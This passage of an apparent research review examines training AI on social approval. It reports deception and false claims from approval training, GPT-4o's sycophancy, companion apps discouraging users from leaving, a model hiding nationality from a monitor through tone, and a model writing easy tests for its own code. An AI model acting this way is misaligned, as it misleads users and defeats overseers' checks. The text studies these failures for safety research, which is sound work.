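| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
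| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing instead of 78. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them, so convincing messages earned the same reward whether or not they were true.

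The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger and more regular than it is. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

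Dishonesty and approval did not always increase together. Qwen made more false claims in its sales pitches but won hardly any more sales, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Still, harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, with the measures also covering populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Training for approval seems to make dishonesty more likely but not inevitable.

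El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated audience preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the gain in persuasiveness also held with people.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-known case outside the laboratory began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

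According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small change in the weights can lead an agent to flatter users instead of being honest. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. The honest reply earns a higher total reward as long as the main signal has over 57% of the weight. If that share falls from 60% to 55%, the flattering reply earns more, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

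The users whom the model flattered had in effect helped to train it, and their approval also helped the update pass its final checks. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

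### How common sycophancy is

Researchers measure several different things under this name. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests, which count how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, how often it echoes the user's opinion on subjects such as politics, and how often it goes too far in protecting the user's self-image. A model could keep its correct answers in arithmetic when users object and still tell every user that they were right to lie to their partner. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work on echoing opinions, which found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred.

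The main measurement of sycophancy in personal advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compared 11 leading models with people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts.

The 49% figure could mean percentage points or a relative increase. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), a Korean article about the study, argues that it must mean percentage points. People affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the most agreeable model did so 94% of the time. An increase of 49 percentage points would mean the average model affirmed users about 88% of the time, whereas a 49% relative increase would give only 58%. Lee also reports results for about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved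 badly. Most commenters had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Lee reports that, on one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants still trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again, so a reward based on their ratings would have favoured the model that gave them worse advice.

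### When the audience itself changes

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) call this kind of problem "social reward hacking" in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They define it as an AI's use of social cues to shape what people want and how they see things, in ways that bring the AI short-term reward at the expense of those people's long-term well-being. The reward might be a good rating, a longer conversation or more personal information. Examples include flattery and an AI companion discouraging its user from leaving. Replika chatbots have tried to talk people out of deleting the app.

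Social reward hacking harms the user, whereas ordinary reward hacking defeats the designer's purpose. An AI companion that keeps lonely people talking for hours may be doing what its maker wants, but it would still be social reward hacking because the users are worse off. Nobody has to intend the harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the most worrying cases may be those where neither the AI system nor the user intends it, because such effects are hard to recognize.

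Kirk and colleagues also worry that a long relationship changes the person who gives the feedback. Designers usually treat people's preferences as fixed and ask whether the AI satisfies them. If the AI gradually makes someone want things that are easier to provide, its ratings go up and nothing looks wrong. Kirk and colleagues offer a framework and reported cases rather than an experiment. They note that most research on how people respond to computers has used single sessions, which can't detect such slow changes.

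None of the experiments above let an agent choose its audience, so the evidence for that form of gaming is the weakest. But an audience can also select itself. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like flattery and half dislike it. If 80% of those who like it and 40% of those who dislike it return each month, those who like it will be two thirds of the audience after one month and 80% after two. Training on their ratings would then produce more flattery, which would drive away more of the users who dislike it.

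### Asking for feedback after the consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they get it have to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. To address this, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*), which predicts what the user will do and what will follow, then shows this prediction to the evaluator before they rate the advice.

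Their main test used a shopping assistant. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see which products have it. The benefit to the customer is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when the cheapest suitable product costs $300 scores 0.75.

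Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell, because the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained in each way:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
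| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people could hardly tell the two assistants apart. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can hide a large difference in quality, and that delaying the rating can correct this. The effect on general sycophancy was much smaller. On a separate test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

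The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, but it must not depend on what the assistant said. If the simulation took the assistant's claim about the television as true, the assistant would again be rewarded for lying. Shopping suits the method unusually well, because a television either has the feature or doesn't, and the buyer soon finds out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulation.

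Hindsight corrects false beliefs better than it undoes changes in what people want. If the assistant talks a customer into wanting an expensive television, the customer may still be pleased with it a year later.

### Approving one step at a time

Some hacks take several steps, with an early step setting up a later one. Farquhar and colleagues try to prevent these with MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximizes:

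reward now + expected later rewards

A MONA agent maximizes:

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

If later rewards don't affect how an agent learns to act now, it gains nothing by preparing a trick that would earn reward later. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, as Knox and Stone did to stop agents from going in circles, except that here the overseer (whoever supplies the reward) considers the long-term consequences.

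In the test closest to social concealment, a language model handled made-up loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

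With ordinary training, the model learned to use its tone to signal an applicant's nationality to itself. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model performed about as well as a model can without using nationality, and its decisions stayed much the same when the researchers changed the nationality on an application.

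The other two tests gave similar results. In one, a model wrote tests for its own code. Under ordinary training it learned to write very easy tests, while the MONA model earned a lower score but wrote code that worked better. In the other, a simple grid world, an ordinary agent blocked a camera to earn a reward twice, but a MONA agent with good guidance did not.

MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward in one step. The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current step. MONA also discourages good plans along with bad ones. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would have trouble learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they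 think better monitoring is enough.

MONA and RLHS also conflict over whether feedback should depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan test on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary, the hidden signals came back. Approval that depends on outcomes rewards whatever produces them, including tricks that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer feedback given in advance, with other methods to deal with flattery. Hindsight seems the better choice for a shopping assistant, where the outcome is easy to check and the main danger is a false claim, but it is riskier for a long task whose steps nobody can fully check.

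### Predicting the audience better

A more accurate model of others should stop an agent from exploiting errors in that model, but it won't necessarily make the agent treat them better. El and Zou's text feedback tests this directly because it trains a model to predict what its audience will think. On average, it won the audience over slightly more often than the simpler method, for example by 5.0 points instead of 4.1 on social media. Harmful messages increased by about one percentage point on average with either method. Similarly, Oguntola and colleagues' agents became better at deceiving an opponent when rewarded for predicting what others believed.

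Concealment and manipulation both require knowing how people will react, so better predictions can make them easier. For example, an agent with an accurate model of its audience might correctly predict a 0.3 chance of disapproval if it defects in secret, and use that prediction to decide to do so.

It may help more to have the model predict how people would react if they knew what the agent had done. Hiding a defection would then leave the figure at 0.8, and the penalty for defecting would still outweigh the gain. Liang and colleagues' method is a limited version of this, since the customer learns one important fact before giving a rating. Training examples are hard to find, because people rarely know everything the agent knows. Full knowledge also wouldn't protect people whose wishes the agent had already changed.

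## Whose expectations should count

An agent could be completely honest with its audience and still do harm, because the audience may approve of the harm or may not include the people who suffer it. So anyone who gives an agent a social reward has to decide whose reactions count. One answer is to start with whoever is around, as children do.

### The case for socializing machines

The argument for making AI sensitive to disapproval has four premises:

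1. Nobody can write down everything that people value. Much of it depends on the situation or is hard to put into words, and a machine will ignore whatever its designers leave out.
2. People first learn how to behave from others' reactions. Babies smile at an approving voice and respond badly to a forbidding one long before they can follow a moral argument.
3. People constantly show these reactions in their faces, voices and posture, so a machine could observe them.
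4. Understanding the reactions isn't enough. Someone who reads people well but doesn't care about them can use the skill to exploit them, so the reactions must affect the machine's goals.

Designers should therefore reward a machine for avoiding the disapproval it expects, and let it learn the details from the people around it.

The first premise is sound, although language models already absorb many values that nobody listed. The problem is the step from the second premise to the conclusion. Others' reactions teach children what their society accepts, which may not be good. Children also have some sympathy already, and they are too weak to do much damage while they learn.

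Supporters of the argument concede that a machine that gave way to all disapproval would hand any single user too much power, and that expressive people would influence it more than quiet ones. The machine might also avoid disapproval by avoiding people. They also accept that a robot strong enough to flip a car can't learn from people's reactions that it shouldn't hurt them, so it needs some prohibitions from the start.

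Their main safeguard is an imagined audience from the wider society, whose expectations can outweigh those of the people present. The mentalist Derren Brown put people under intense social pressure to commit a staged murder for a television programme. They would probably have resisted if they had known that viewers were watching. But this safeguard works only if the wider society has better values than the people present.

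### When the audience approves of cruelty

Suppose 90 members of an online group enjoy mocking the other 10. An assistant can join in, stay out of it or object, and it correctly predicts how much each person will approve:

| Assistant's choice | Approval from each of the 90 | Approval from each of the 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join in | 2 | −10 | 0.8 |
| Stay out | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Object | −3 | 5 | −2.2 |

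An assistant that maximizes average approval joins in, although it hides nothing and counts the victims' reactions in full.

Outsiders might be appalled by an action, but sometimes the whole society approves of it. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues write in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that hostile emotions can lead people to see other groups as less than human. People who see others this way may not notice their suffering, and a machine that learned from them might not register the victims' reactions either.

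### Norms that hardly anyone likes

People sometimes show approval they don't feel. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) simulates how a few fanatics can get a whole population to enforce a norm that almost everyone privately opposes. People both comply with the norm and enforce it because they fear what others will think. Someone who merely complies may look insincere, and criticizing others is an easy way to look like a believer.

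The model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few believers always comply and put pressure on neighbours who don't. Each disbeliever has a conviction S, spread evenly between 0 and 0.38, and compares it with the social pressure:

pressure = (neighbours enforcing the norm − neighbours enforcing its opposite) / all neighbours

A disbeliever complies if the pressure is above S, and also starts enforcing the norm if the pressure is above S + 0.125. The extra 0.125 represents the cost of enforcement. These rules give the following shares:

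| Enforcers minus opponents, among eight neighbours | Disbelievers who comply | Disbelievers who also enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% |

The norm didn't spread when the researchers scattered five believers among 995 disbelievers. But when they put a few believers next to each other, the believers won over their neighbours, who pressured their own neighbours, until nearly everyone was enforcing the norm and the believers could stop enforcing it. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents didn't prevent the norm from spreading.

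The norm didn't spread when every agent could see all the others, or when the researchers replaced more than about a tenth of the local links with random ones. Centola and colleagues call this a sampling problem, because agents who see only their neighbours overestimate the norm's support.

The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often. There is some evidence from people, though. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, demonstrated false enforcement in laboratory experiments. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, summarize Willer and colleagues as arguing that observers think enforcers are more sincere than people who don't enforce, even though enforcers are more likely to have broken the norm in private.

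This is a problem for agents that learn from sanctions, like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, because the amount of enforcement can be a misleading measure of support. In one version of the model, there was more enforcement when almost nobody believed in the norm than when many did. Disbelievers who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it. They then stopped enforcing it because they no longer had to prove their sincerity, and the norm collapsed.

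An AI that joined in enforcing the norm would also add to the pressure. If two of each person's eight neighbours were such AIs, the table implies that a third of disbelievers would begin enforcing the norm too.

Observing more people would help an agent only before the norm takes over. Once everyone enforces it, even a complete survey of public behaviour would show unanimous support. The agent would then need to know what people say in private. In a 1951 experiment, people publicly agreed with a group's judgement that they knew was false, but stopped when the experimenter promised them anonymity.

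### Opposed audiences and silent ones

Two audiences can also make opposite demands. A care robot might live with an elderly man whose daughter wants it to report what he eats, while he wants this kept private. The robot loses 5 points from his disapproval if it reports openly, or 5 from hers if it refuses. It could instead report to her and tell him that it doesn't. If there is a 20% chance that they find out, and each would then disapprove by 10 points, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. The robot therefore does best by deceiving him, which it would have no reason to do if only one person's disapproval counted.

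Some people affected by an agent's actions may not react because they are far away, not yet born, too young to understand or afraid to complain. A reward that adds up observed reactions counts each of them as zero, the same as someone who doesn't mind. Sun and colleagues' courteous car had this fault when it blocked a third driver whose inconvenience wasn't included in its reward.

An agent could imagine how absent people would react, but it would base its predictions mostly on people who do react. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward is more useful here than his Approval Reward because it depends on how someone feels, even if that person has never heard of the agent. The agent can therefore care about a baby, who can't judge its conduct.

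### The moral circle

Caring about how others feel raises the question of which beings count. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes this as the problem of getting the right "moral circle". An AI that leaves people out may be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria, while one that includes teddy bears may spend resources on their welfare that it could have spent on people.

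Byrnes thinks that people have inborn detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but people differ about cases in between, such as flies. Their views can also change, as when someone who thinks of bees as little machines starts to care about them after reading a blog post or because their friends do.

People can also stop counting someone's feelings to escape painful sympathy. Byrnes's examples in *Social drives 1* include paying attention to a person's deformities instead of their face, and thinking of them as an automaton. Byrnes cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient, as a real case of the opposite error. He also speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until sometime between 1300 and 800 BC, which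 might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols.

Byrnes is inclined to have an AI care about people specifically, and about animals only as far as people want it to. He says people generally want animals treated well if it requires no sacrifice. But it often requires some, and then this design gives animals no protection beyond what people want. Detectors for faces and voices could also respond to computer-generated characters, so anyone who could produce thousands of them might sway the AI.

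Including every doubtful case with a small weight can still give those cases a large total weight. For example, if an insect counted for a hundredth as much as a person, a trillion insects would count for as much as 10 billion people, more than the whole human population.

### Giving some people more weight

One response to a cruel majority is to give more weight to the reactions of the people most affected. In the mockery example, the assistant stays out once each victim's reaction counts more than 2.7 times as much as anyone else's, and objects once it counts more than 3.6 times as much. Another rule is to choose the action whose worst reaction is least bad, which also makes the assistant stay out. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 training method named after this kind of rule.

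Choosing the weights already requires a moral judgement about who is being wronged, but the agent was supposed to learn such judgements from people's reactions. Weighting reactions also gives people a reason to exaggerate them. Byrnes points out that if an agent cares about someone's feelings, that person can manipulate it through the feelings they show. If the 90 mockers each showed disapproval of −11 whenever the assistant didn't join in, that would be lower than the worst reaction to joining in, −10, so the rule that protects the worst-off would make the assistant join in.

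### Learning local norms

A single average also hides differences between cultures. *CuMA* (2026) warns that training one model for everyone often gives it Western values, and *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) objects that averaging feedback suppresses individuality. An agent could instead learn the norms of the place where it works.

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 300 people in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Participants played a cooking game in which two chefs made onion soup in separate kitchens. The player had onions close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk further to get them. The player could pass onions across, which left less time to make soup. In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White players shared 0.14.

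The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 to the one trained on White players. The agent trained on Latino players also favoured sharing more than the other agent did in six new kitchen layouts, and it donated more often in a different task where it could give money to a poorer agent.

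This is good evidence that an agent can learn a level of generosity and apply it elsewhere, but the researchers had to tell it that money in the new task corresponded to onions. They also didn't check whether the two groups of people would differ in the same way when donating money.

The study is weaker evidence that culture explains the difference. The gap between the groups was less than half a standard deviation, so many White players shared more than many Latino ones. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and gender may also have affected sharing. Players whose partner helped them in the second round then shared about twice as much as they had at first, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. An agent that judged people by their group would miss how much a minute of help can change their behavior.

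Inverse reinforcement learning also finds what a group does, which may not be what its members think is right. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent could learn a group's prejudices this way, as children do from adults. They suggest filters to block discriminatory behaviour, but those filters need a standard that doesn't come from the group.

Users could choose the standard themselves. *CommunityBench* (2026) describes work on models that let users select a "normative frame". Letting users choose allows for disagreement about manners or religion, but it also lets a user who wants to mistreat someone choose a frame that permits it.

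### What people would approve of on reflection

Another possibility is to ask what people would approve of if they knew more and had time to think. This works best against unpopular norms, because most people already oppose them in private. It could also help when cruelty depends on false beliefs about the victims. It offers less protection against people who understand the harm and still enjoy it.

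Byrnes doesn't know how to give an AI this goal. He has ideas for making an AI care about simple, concrete things, or things that immediate feedback can teach. But nobody can observe how an idealized version of a person would react, so training examples would have to come from someone's theory of good reflection, and a different theory could lead to different answers.

Reflection can also change people's values. Byrnes's "value drift dilemma" resembles his dilemma about updating an AI's reactions. If designers don't lock in some values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what an AI will want later, but locking them in prevents moral growth. He again leans towards allowing change and relying on the AI's foresight, but foresight won't help if the AI cares about the wrong things.

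### Fixed moral limits

The last of the four answers is to forbid a few actions regardless of what the audience thinks. It is the only one that doesn't depend on anyone's reactions, so it holds even when most people approve of cruelty or the victim doesn't complain. It also means a robot doesn't have to hurt someone to learn that it shouldn't.

The people who set fixed limits may share the prejudices of their time, though. Rules can also forbid the right action in an unforeseen case, as the rule against betraying a cooperator did in Tennant and colleagues' game where both players needed to defect. Even some supporters of fixed limits for socialized machines see a case for removing the limits later, since violence is occasionally the least bad option. But an AI that has learned its values from a cruel society would be a poor judge of when to remove them.

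A short list of limits is easier to defend than a long one. Most people can agree that a robot shouldn't kill, and a mistake there can't be undone. Local learning is better suited to questions like how to greet someone, where norms differ and a mistake causes only embarrassment. Most of the hard cases fall in between. A rule against killing doesn't settle whether the care robot should report what the old man eats, and the norms of his culture may differ from those of his daughter's.
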